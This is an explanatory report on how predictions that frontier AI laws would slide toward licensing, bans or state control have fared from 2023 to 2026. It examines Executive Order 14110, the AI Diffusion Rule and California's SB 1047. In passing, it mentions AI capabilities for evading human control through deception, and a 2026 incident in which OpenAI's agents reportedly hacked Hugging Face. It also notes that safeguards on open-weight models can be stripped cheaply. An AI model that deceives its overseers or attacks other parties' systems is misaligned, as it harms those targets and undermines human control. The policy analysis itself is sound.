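# Slippery-slope predictions about frontier AI laws, 2023–2026, and what came of them

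## What a slippery-slope claim about AI law says, and how to check it

A slippery-slope claim is a prediction that a first measure, acceptable or minor in itself, will lead to a later and much worse one. Such predictions have been common since 2023 in debates over laws for the most capable AI systems. Opponents of new rules have predicted that modest reporting requirements would grow into government licensing, bans on freely downloadable models, or state control of AI companies. Supporters of state-level rules have predicted that preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would leave the industry with hardly any oversight.

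Scott Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* (2024) contains one of the clearest statements of such a claim, though Aaronson rejected it. Aaronson, a quantum complexity theorist who had just returned from two years at OpenAI, was defending a California AI safety bill then on Governor Gavin Newsom's desk. He thought the bill was mild, little more than a safety plan and a lawsuit clause for the biggest developers, and only one argument against it made sense to him. According to that argument, the bill was a "stalking horse" and its contents were irrelevant. Once people worried about AI catastrophes had a say in policy, they would "take a mile rather than an inch, and kill the whole AI industry."

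The claim has a first step (SB 1047), a feared outcome (the death of the industry), and a political route between them, in which a legislature that acknowledges a fear strengthens the people who hold it. Aaronson replied that the same argument would defeat any AI regulation. His reply works against the claim as he phrased it, because the route doesn't depend on what the bill contains. But the phrasing was his own reconstruction, and a commenter under the post thought it too weak. The commenter thought the slippery slope was regulating a technology before it had done significant harm. A claim is harder to dismiss and easier to check when it names a definite outcome and a definite route.

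### Frontier models, compute thresholds and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and most have used a compute threshold, a cutoff based on training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act sets it at 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose AI model (the Act's term for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many products) poses "systemic risk". California's SB 53 of 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) uses 10^26 and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

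Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations would take roughly ten thousand such chips a year. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, so the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds amounted to about twenty months of growth.

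Compute appealed to lawmakers mainly for practical reasons. Heim and Koessler point out that it tracks capability at least roughly, that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that an outsider such as a cloud provider can verify it. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. But it measures risk poorly, since some large models are harmless and some small ones may not be. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, also warned that a developer could train several models below the threshold and combine their outputs. There is also disagreement about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would leave out fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a model, while SB 53 includes it.

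Because compute is such a crude measure, several of its defenders want to use it only to pick out models for closer study. Heim and Koessler call it an "initial filter", and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) holds that it should never decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Other supporters do want to use thresholds to decide who may train a model, as some critics suspect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a system, also indexed to compute, in which only developers who submit to oversight would be authorized to train potentially risky frontier models.

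An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs, so that anyone can run or modify it. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer withdraw or correct the model, as it could if it had kept them on its own servers. Aaronson also noted in the discussion under his post that anyone with the weights can easily strip out a model's safety measures. A rule that holds developers responsible for what others later do with a model therefore burdens open releases more, even if it never mentions them.

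### The ladder of government powers

Many arguments about whether a prediction came true turn on how much power the government actually acquired. The possible powers run from weak to strong:

1. A voluntary commitment is a promise that the government cannot enforce. In May 2026, EY reports, several leading developers agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within the Commerce Department, access to frontier models before release. A developer that walked away would break no law.
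2. A reporting duty obliges a developer to tell the government or the public about a model, its tests or its incidents. The developer needs no permission to proceed. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but, as *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* complains, it empowers nobody to block a release.
3. An audit adds an outsider who checks the developer's account. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would require review by independent verification organizations, which are private auditors with government approval. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), an under secretary of commerce would license these organizations. The license in that bill belongs to the auditor, and the model needs none.
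4. Liability makes a developer pay for harm afterwards, in court. No official looks at the model first. A Senate draft that Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes would place a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable precautions, on AI firms.
5. A power to halt a release lets officials stop a particular model or company while everyone else carries on without asking. Under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".
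6. Licensing reverses the default, so that nobody may train, release or export a model without prior permission. If the regulator does nothing, a model under a halting power goes out and a model under a licensing rule stays in.
7. A ban leaves nothing to apply for. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 that they would seek a permanent one on developing or deploying "superintelligence".
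8. State direction means that officials decide what a company builds or whom it serves. A ban costs a developer a product; state direction takes away control of the business.

Predictions of AI licensing had real proposals behind them from the start. Guha and colleagues record that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license advanced AI systems, and that two bipartisan pairs of senators, Lindsey Graham with Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal with Josh Hawley, put forward licensing plans. But these proposals are weak evidence about whether a reporting law would help licensing pass.

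These powers can overlap. Guha and colleagues describe registration, in which developers give regulators information about their systems, and note that it may come with a ban on unregistered models, which makes it much more restrictive than a reporting duty alone. Liability can also stop a developer from releasing a model that no official has forbidden. When commenters objected that SB 1047 might keep a developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, Aaronson answered that, for such a model, this was the intended effect.

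The hardest boundary to judge is between a voluntary arrangement and de facto licensing, where no statute requires permission but developers cannot safely release a model without the government's assent. President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026 shows why a policy's text alone may not settle which one it is. The order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other partners receive it, and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that it explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements. The arrangement is voluntary on paper, but whether a developer could decline without consequences depends on how officials behave.

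### The routes that critics allege

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), UCLA law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A materially raises the probability that other people will bring about decision B, even if B is not inevitable. A sensible line between A and B does not prevent a slope if later voters and legislators will not draw it.

Four routes recur in the AI debate. The first is reusing a legal power. Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a national-defense statute, and a critic could fear that a later president would use the same statute to demand more than reports. In Volokh's parallel example, gun registration could give police probable cause to search registered owners' homes if a ban followed.

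Information and machinery can carry over in the same way, and Volokh uses invented numbers to show that this can happen without anyone changing their views. Suppose a town is deciding on street cameras. Of its voters, 20 percent want none, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want cameras with it, but 30 percent of each of the last two groups think any cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition fails with 42 percent of the vote, while one for plain cameras passes with 56 percent. Once the cameras are installed and paid for, the cost objection is gone and face recognition passes with 60 percent, so the voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least.

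The example applies fairly well to AI. Guha and colleagues thought licensing might be infeasible because it needs a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and standards for testing models before release, all of which would take months or years to set up. A government that already collects test results and employs people to read them has part of this in place, which makes licensing easier to introduce. But that doesn't create support for licensing, and Volokh's slope only works if a majority wanted the stronger measure all along and held back because of what it would take to set up.

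The second route is mission creep, in which an agency with staff and a budget looks for more to do and grows beyond the purpose it was created for. Volokh's paper offers less support for this route, since it is mostly about voters, legislators and judges. The closest mechanism he describes is "enforcement need", where a weakly enforced law creates pressure for a stricter one because people dislike seeing any law ignored.

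The third route is a change in the threshold, which some laws make easier than others. Executive Order 14110 required the commerce secretary to update the technical conditions for reporting "as needed on a regular basis", with no vote in Congress. SB 53 requires a state department to review its definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Heim and Koessler observe that better algorithms allow a dangerous model to be trained with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, and that cheaper compute brings smaller firms within the law's scope, which is a reason to raise it. Cheaper compute therefore widens a law's reach even if the threshold stays the same.

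Finally, a victory can strengthen the coalition that won it. Aaronson's stalking horse is an example. Volokh's explanation is that legislators are unsure how powerful a movement is and treat its last win as evidence. He concludes that people who strongly oppose a movement's larger aims may reasonably oppose its small proposals too, though he admits that doing so can look ill-mannered and tempt them to claim that the small proposals are bad in themselves.

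Volokh also suggests ways to make a first step safer, such as pairing it with an assurance against the later step or bundling it with something the other side wants. The June 2026 order gives such an assurance by excluding licensing, though a president can withdraw it as easily as he gave it. The Senate draft looks like a bundle, since it combines a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state AI laws.

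### Three questions for each prediction

Did the feared outcome occur? Did the first step contribute to it? Had enough time passed to tell?

Checking whether a prediction came true means comparing what happened with the specific power the prediction named. If a critic predicted licensing and the government obtained only a reporting duty, the predicted outcome did not occur, however unwelcome the duty was. But if developers in practice had to wait for approval, a supporter of the law cannot dismiss the prediction just because no statute uses the word "licensing".

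The second question is harder to answer. Volokh planned to base his paper on historical cases but gave up that plan because it is generally very hard to know whether B would have happened without A. In AI policy, it is often easy to find another explanation for B. WLRN, for example, connects the 2026 shutdown and oversight bills to an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face. Legislators might have written those bills even if no state had passed a reporting law. A later measure would be better evidence of a slope if it relied on the earlier law's legal authority, was carried out by the agency the earlier law created, or used the earlier law's definitions.

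Many of these predictions are hard to check because the measures were recent, short-lived or never in force. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months, and shortly after it ended, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) identified no model above 10^26 operations. SB 1047 never became law, so predictions about its effects could not be tested directly. Other proposals are still under consideration. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety rules but calls the scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Volokh thinks that public awareness of a slippery slope sometimes prevents the slide, so a failed prediction may still have been reasonable.

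### Timeline of the measures

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which includes a reporting duty for developers of large models.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 20 January 2025: Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.
- July 2025: A proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws fails in Congress.
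- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI regulation.
- March 2026: The White House sends Congress recommendations for a unified federal approach, which WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarizes.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary government access to frontier models.
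- June 2026: The federal government forces a frontier model off the market.
- 23 July 2026: House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.
- September 2026: Sanders and Casar announce their superintelligence ban, and details emerge of the Senate draft on unsafe models.
- November 2026: Representative Lori Trahan reworks the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only less stringent state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

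## The 2023 executive order: would reporting lead to licensing?

Most of Executive Order 14110 instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 put duties on private companies. The developer of a very large model would have to tell the government about it, a requirement that critics who feared licensing could object to as a definite first step toward it.

### What section 4.2 required

The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. The term roughly meant general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons,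 finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Such a model met the definition even if it had safeguards.

A developer can't be sure before training whether a model will fit that description, so the order relied on numbers until the secretary set better ones:

- for models in general, more than 10^26 operations of training compute;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, more than 10^23 operations;
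- for computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in machines that sit in one data center and share a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days. Heim and Koessler calculated that building one would take about 320,000 A100 chips. The biological threshold was far lower, and a small biotechnology company could afford to reach it by running about ten A100s for a year.

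Developers had to report any training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights, and how they protected both the training and the weights from attackers. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and describe what they had done in response. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued testing guidance, they had to share only the results of any tests they had already run on subjects such as biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. Anyone who owned a large enough cluster of computers had to report its location and total computing power.

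A separate part of section 4.2 told the secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models. It relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Mondaq (2023) noted that the order also extended identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services, going further than an order of January 2021.

### The Defense Production Act objection

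Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure what the country needed for defense from private industry. Mehra (2025) describes the act's powers in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Title I lets the president put defense orders ahead of a manufacturer's other customers. Title III lets him expand production with loans and subsidies. Title VII contains various other powers, including section 705, which lets him demand information.

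The order cited the Act as a whole without naming a provision, and critics thought none of its provisions gave the necessary authority. *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's record of a subcommittee hearing on 21 March 2024, presents their case most fully. Nancy Mace, the Republican chair, called this use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal". She cited a letter that twenty state attorneys general had sent to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 2 February. In passages quoted at the hearing, the attorneys general described the order as "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". They also objected to an "opaque and undemocratic process" of review behind closed doors, which they expected to discourage development and entrench large incumbents.

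Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made the argument to the subcommittee in more detail. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) identified section 705 as the most likely basis for the reporting duty but argued that the government mostly uses that section to find out where industrial capacity needs expanding. Section 4.2 would increase the number of filings but not industrial capacity. He added that the Constitution leaves lawmaking to Congress, and that the Act is for emergencies, whereas the order named no emergency and imposed "ongoing" duties.

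Mehra's argument was narrower. She accepted that section 705 is broadly worded, but argued that the reports it allows must serve the Act's purposes and that bias, transparency and ethical development are too remote from national defense. She pointed to *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required a clear "nexus" between an executive order and the purposes of the statute it relies on.

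Mace objected that the country was not at war, but the Defense Production Act, as Mehra quotes it, also covers defense requirements in peacetime. When a member asked whether any president had used the Act to extract information from companies, two witnesses said they knew of no earlier case, although Chilson's own written testimony mentioned the industrial surveys. Unlike those surveys, the order created a standing duty to hand over safety results for commercial products. The administration held that the national security threat from AI justified this, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described the order as drawing on the "outer bounds" of existing authority, which seems about right. No court ruled on whether the order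 exceeded that authority before it ended.

The legal objection is separate from the prediction that reporting would lead to licensing. If Congress had enacted section 4.2 word for word, the objection would have disappeared, but the case for fearing licensing would not have changed. Mehra even thought a president could lawfully use the Act to make developers disclose security vulnerabilities, or train their models to counter hostile AI, if the order addressed specific threats to national defense.

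The legal objection did become a prediction about precedent. Mace asked whether a later government could use the same reasoning to demand sensitive plans and data from firms in any emerging field. Three of the four witnesses thought so, and Chilson said the order offered "no limiting principle". Written testimony that the Cato Institute published for the hearing warned against assuming that only officials one agrees with would use such authority. That warning looks more justified since the Trump administration threatened to use the Act against the AI developer Anthropic. But any slope began before AI. Mehra lists earlier cases in which both parties stretched the Act, including Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open and Biden's intervention in the baby-formula shortage.

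### Who predicted licensing?

Licensing had already been publicly proposed when Biden signed the order, so critics had reason to take the prospect seriously. On 16 May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability and could take a license away. That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as an example.

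Even so, explicit predictions that section 4.2 would lead to licensing are hard to find. Adam Thierer came closest. On the day of the order, he warned in the R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* that the country could burden developers with "many layers of bureaucratic permission slips" before any product could launch. He presented this as a danger rather than a forecast, and the path he described hardly involved reporting. He expected agencies to turn NIST's voluntary risk framework into a "back-door regulatory regime", with the FTC as the de facto AI regulator and federal purchasing terms as another means of control.

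The order gave him some support. Section 4.3 directed the Department of Homeland Security to build NIST's framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and directed officials to take steps to mandate those guidelines, or parts of them, within 240 days of their completion. The order therefore provided for a move from voluntary guidance to binding rules, but for infrastructure operators, not for the release of models. The steps toward a mandate were due under the order around the end of 2024, but no mandate followed before the order ended.

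Chilson described a similar mechanism. He counted 136 deliverables in the order, including 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations, and argued that guidance would "lay the groundwork for follow-on action". The FTC could treat a company's failure to follow published best practice as unfair, and courts could adopt NIST's testing standards as the standard of care in lawsuits. These are plausible routes to enforcement and liability, but neither leads to licensing.

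Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, worried more about open models. In Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, he wrote that phrases like "safe and secure" would become "springboards for further regulations", and he compared the order's language about dangerous capabilities to that once used to restrict encryption. But in July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which studied open models under the order, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights.

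At the March hearing, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute expressed most directly the concern that innovators "would have to seek permission from the government". She also told the subcommittee that developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming. Section 4.2 required neither. Later she told Mace, more carefully, that the order signaled to developers that the government expected them to ask first. In her statement she also made a testable prediction, that "once power is given to the administrative state, it is unlikely to be returned."

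According to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024), Senator Ted Cruz argued that a bipartisan AI innovation bill and several others before the Senate Commerce Committee were intended to expand the order. He offered an amendment to rescind the order, which the committee blocked by 14 votes to 12. Maria Cantwell, the committee's Democratic chair and a sponsor of the innovation bill, replied that the order was not in any of the legislation. The innovation bill never became law.

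In January 2025, Mehra drew the most direct link between the reports and later rules. She thought the information served less to protect defense supplies than to inform "future regulatory frameworks". On this view, reporting prepares for some kind of regulation. That claim is modest and hard to dispute, since governments often collect information to decide whether to regulate.

### Reporting without permission

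Section 4.2 contained no approval step, so the claim that it amounted to licensing was wrong. A company whose tests showed that its model could help someone build a biological weapon had to send the results to the Commerce Department and describe its precautions, but nothing in the section stopped it from then releasing the model.

Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness in March, called the order "preparation" and said its purpose was accountability. She agreed that it would be better for Congress to set the terms, and blamed its failure to do so for the use of the Defense Production Act. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, argued that the president was obliged to act because Congress had passed none of the AI bills before it.

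Critics could reply that supporters called the order a beginning. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Senator Mark Warner described it as "a good step forward" and asked for additional legislation. Scientific American called the reporting duty a first, though limited, step toward mandated transparency. These remarks are good evidence that supporters wanted more law, but not that they wanted licensing, since Scientific American was discussing transparency and Warner didn't specify what the legislation should do.

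Thierer's better reply at the hearing concerned informal pressure. He said governments had used such information before to curb behavior or intimidate people without due process. An official who holds a company's test results can pressure the company to delay a release without any legal power to forbid it, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may comply, which would be de facto licensing. But officials would first need reports on frontier models, and the reporting threshold was so high that there may have been few to collect.

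### From proposed rule to revocation

The reporting duty took effect roughly on schedule. In late January 2024 the administration announced that developers of the most powerful systems now had to share safety test results with Commerce, according to SC Magazine's *4 takeaways from Biden administration’s update to AI security goals*. Chilson told the March hearing he had heard that some companies received requests as early as mid-December. The requests puzzled him because the common understanding was that no existing model had reached the threshold. He guessed that Commerce was relying on the order's wording about an intent to develop such a model.

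In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, proposed a rule that would require companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and on large computing clusters, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau relied on its authority to conduct industrial surveys under section 705, the legal basis that Chilson had identified and thought inadequate. The rule would also raise the network speed in the definition of a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which by itself would reduce the number of clusters covered. The proposal was the first test of how officials would use their power to revise the thresholds. They left the 10^26 threshold unchanged and added no approval step.

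The bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Mace had told the hearing that the new powers had "no logical sunset", and Huddleston had thought the government was unlikely to give them up, but both were wrong about this order. Sinofsky came closer in 2023, when he complained that each new president reverses a batch of his predecessor's orders on the first day. Critics had objected that the reporting duty rested on an executive order rather than a statute, which also meant that the next president could end it in a day.

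### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration did create a licensing requirement for AI models in its last week. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came from the same Bureau of Industry and Security and dealt mainly with exports of advanced chips. It also required a license to export the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* described the result as "a global licensing regime for closed AI models".

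The export rule was a form of licensing, although it had large exceptions. It didn't cover published weights or closed models weaker than the best open one. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could move weights to many destinations without applying for individual licenses. A developer could still train and release a model at home without needing permission, and sell foreign customers access to it on American servers. Even so, a defender of the 2023 order can't say that the government never went beyond reporting.

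It is harder to say how much the export rule owed to the order. The clearest link is the 10^26 threshold. The order had already used that figure to identify models worth watching, so it was available to the officials writing the export rule, who worked in the same bureau that had proposed the reporting rule four months earlier. The order's provisions on cloud customers also reflected the concern about foreign access.

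The bureau, however, based the Diffusion Rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which ordinarily controls exports through licensing. The rule extended controls on advanced chips that the bureau had introduced in October 2022, a year before the order. The bureau didn't need the Defense Production Act or any developer's report to write it. When Trump revoked the order, the rule stayed in place, and Reason criticized him for letting Biden's export controls take effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

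The Diffusion Rule is the strongest evidence for the critics, but it shows only that one rule can require a license at the same threshold another uses for reporting. It does not show that the reports made the license possible, and the chip controls explain the rule better than the executive order does.

### How the prediction fared

The prediction was wrong about section 4.2. The reporting duty never became a requirement for permission to train or release a model in the United States, and the one proposal to develop it further would only have required more regular reports. Licensing did appear in a narrow form, for exports, but it developed mostly separately from the reporting duty and never took practical effect. The government's action against a frontier model in June 2026, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls de facto licensing, came long after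 the duty had ended.

The critics' other predictions were somewhat more accurate. Chilson and Mace were right to worry that the Defense Production Act had become a convenient tool for presidents dealing with AI, even if Biden's order was only one of several uses that stretched the Act. Thierer was right that the order was meant to turn some voluntary guidance into mandates, though time ran out before that happened.

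Because the order was revoked, the longer-term version of the claim was never tested. Nobody can know whether the bureau would have lowered the threshold, or what officials would have done with a report showing that a model was dangerous a week before its release, or whether the courts would have struck the duty down first. Such a report would have tested whether reporting would turn into a requirement for permission, because officials with alarming results and no power to act have a strong reason to ask for that power. The critics may also have helped to prevent what they feared. Republicans made the order a target, and Mehra was writing about Trump's vow to repeal it before Trump took office.

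## California's SB 1047: would it ban open models and drive developers away?

SB 1047 drew more specific and more alarming predictions than the executive order had. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Over the next seven months, critics predicted that it would effectively ban open models, send developers to prison over paperwork, push AI companies out of California, and give regulators a power they would steadily expand. The text changed several times, so a prediction that was reasonable in February could be wrong by the end of August.

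### The first version

Within days of the bill's introduction, Dean Ball, an analyst of state and local policy, criticized it in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*. The bill applied to "covered models", which the first version defined as models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 and any others likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Ball worried that a test tied to 2024 performance would cover smaller and cheaper models every year, because developers of open models specialize in matching older results with much less compute.

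Before training began, a developer could certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, even after later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or to cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

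A developer that couldn't certify this would have to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, follow safety guidance from many outside bodies, and not train it if an unreasonable risk remained. Before release, the developer would also have to prevent people from causing critical harm with the model or anything derived from it. A new Frontier Model Division would oversee all this and could charge developers fees to fund its work.

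### The final version

The legislature passed a heavily amended bill at the end of August. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, using compute worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Under the bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties.

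Smaller modifications could produce a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. Because of a drafting quirk, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. But when testing the model, the developer still had to consider what others might do to it after training, including removing its safeguards.

The bill required the developer to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, test the model for critical harms before release, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it judged that risk itself and had 30 days after release to file a statement of compliance. The bill was not a licensing law, because no official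 had to approve anything beforehand.

The bill gave enforcement to the attorney general, who could seek civil penalties if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model with $100 million in training compute, that meant $10 million and $30 million. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. But the final text limited only civil penalties in this way, not injunctions, so a court might have halted a release before any harm.

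Most of the amendments answered a particular objection.

| Objection | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| The bill would cover small developers | 10^26 operations, or similar performance | 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute |
| Nobody can vouch for a model before training it | Certification before training | Testing before release, with "reasonable care" |
| Developers would answer for models that others had rebuilt | No point at which responsibility passed to the modifier | Responsibility passes at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million of fine-tuning |
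| Nobody can shut down published weights | Shutdown of "a covered model", without qualification | Shutdown only of models the developer controls |
| Mistakes in paperwork would lead to prison | Penalty of perjury | Civil liability for false statements |
| The state could penalize firms before any harm | Penalties for negligent safety practices | Penalties only for actual harm or an imminent threat |
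| The new regulator would be too powerful | Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board, with enforcement left to the attorney general |

Anthropic, which would have been subject to the bill, asked for the change to penalties. It later gave the bill measured support, according to Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), while some advocates of regulation thought the amendments had weakened the bill.

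### Would it have banned open models?

Ball predicted in February that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". This was a serious argument against the first version. A developer that publishes weights can't stop others from modifying them, so it could not promise to prevent misuse of derived models. Its only alternative was to certify, before training, that the model would not come close to a hazardous capability even after modification. Few developers working near the frontier could have done that honestly. "All" was an exaggeration because the bill didn't cover weaker models, but its performance test would have covered more of them over time.

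By the summer, the dispute had moved to the shutdown requirement, which critics called the "kill switch". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist with her own AI startup, argued in a Fortune op-ed on 6 August that it would "devastate the open-source community" because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else might delete (Li, 2024). Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the same point the next day, writing in a letter that no entrepreneur would build on a system if its developer "could pull the plug at any time" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

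Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who favors AI regulation, replied to Li in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest version, the shutdown requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. Wiener said he had never intended it to. But the text was ambiguous when Li wrote. Brookings points out that an amendment of 20 June had limited the duty to shut down derivatives, which included unmodified copies, to those "controlled by a developer", but had put no such limit on the duty to shut down "a covered model". Li's reading was possible, though not the most natural one. The final amendments removed the ambiguity, so the kill-switch argument against open models no longer applied.

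The argument about liability was stronger. Lofgren predicted that if the original developer were liable for other people's misuse, "the natural response" would be to stop releasing open models. The final text still barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. Brookings notes that a determined user could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that publishing a dangerous model was careless, whatever protections the developer had built in. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that compliance would remain a significant burden for open developers even after the amendments, because they cannot track how others modify their models.

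Wiener replied that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law. Brookings likewise argued that the bill affected open models only to the extent that it required more care than existing law. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disputed this, arguing that the bill would add real liability because software contracts usually rule out negligence claims for purely economic loss. That is a fair point about business customers, but most victims of a biological attack would have no contract with the developer.

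Other supporters accepted that the bill might stop some releases and thought it should. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation", Kohler reports, and argued that open models carry a risk of irreversible harm.

The prediction of a ban was wrong about the final bill. Wiener said in July that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations, so the bill would not have applied to any existing open model. It also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But Lofgren's forecast about how developers would behave was plausible for the largest future models. A company can't easily tell in advance what a jury will find unreasonable, and keeping the weights private would have been safer. Unlike the EU AI Act, which exempts open developers from some duties, SB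 1047 gave them no exemption.

Li's claim that the bill would be a "death knell" for academic AI depended on the same forecast. She acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, so the bill would have had almost no direct effect on universities. The indirect effect could have been larger if companies had stopped publishing the models they paid to train, because students and researchers study those models.

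### Prison for paperwork

Ball raised the prospect of prison in February, when he wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety "would be guilty of a felony". Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, spread the idea much further with an open letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". More than 140 companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Wiener called the jail claim "categorically false".

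Wiener was right that "good faith mistakes are not perjury." Perjury in California requires a person to willfully state as true something they know to be false. A developer who honestly believed a model was safe would not have committed perjury if someone later used it in an attack. Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win them, because intent is hard to prove.

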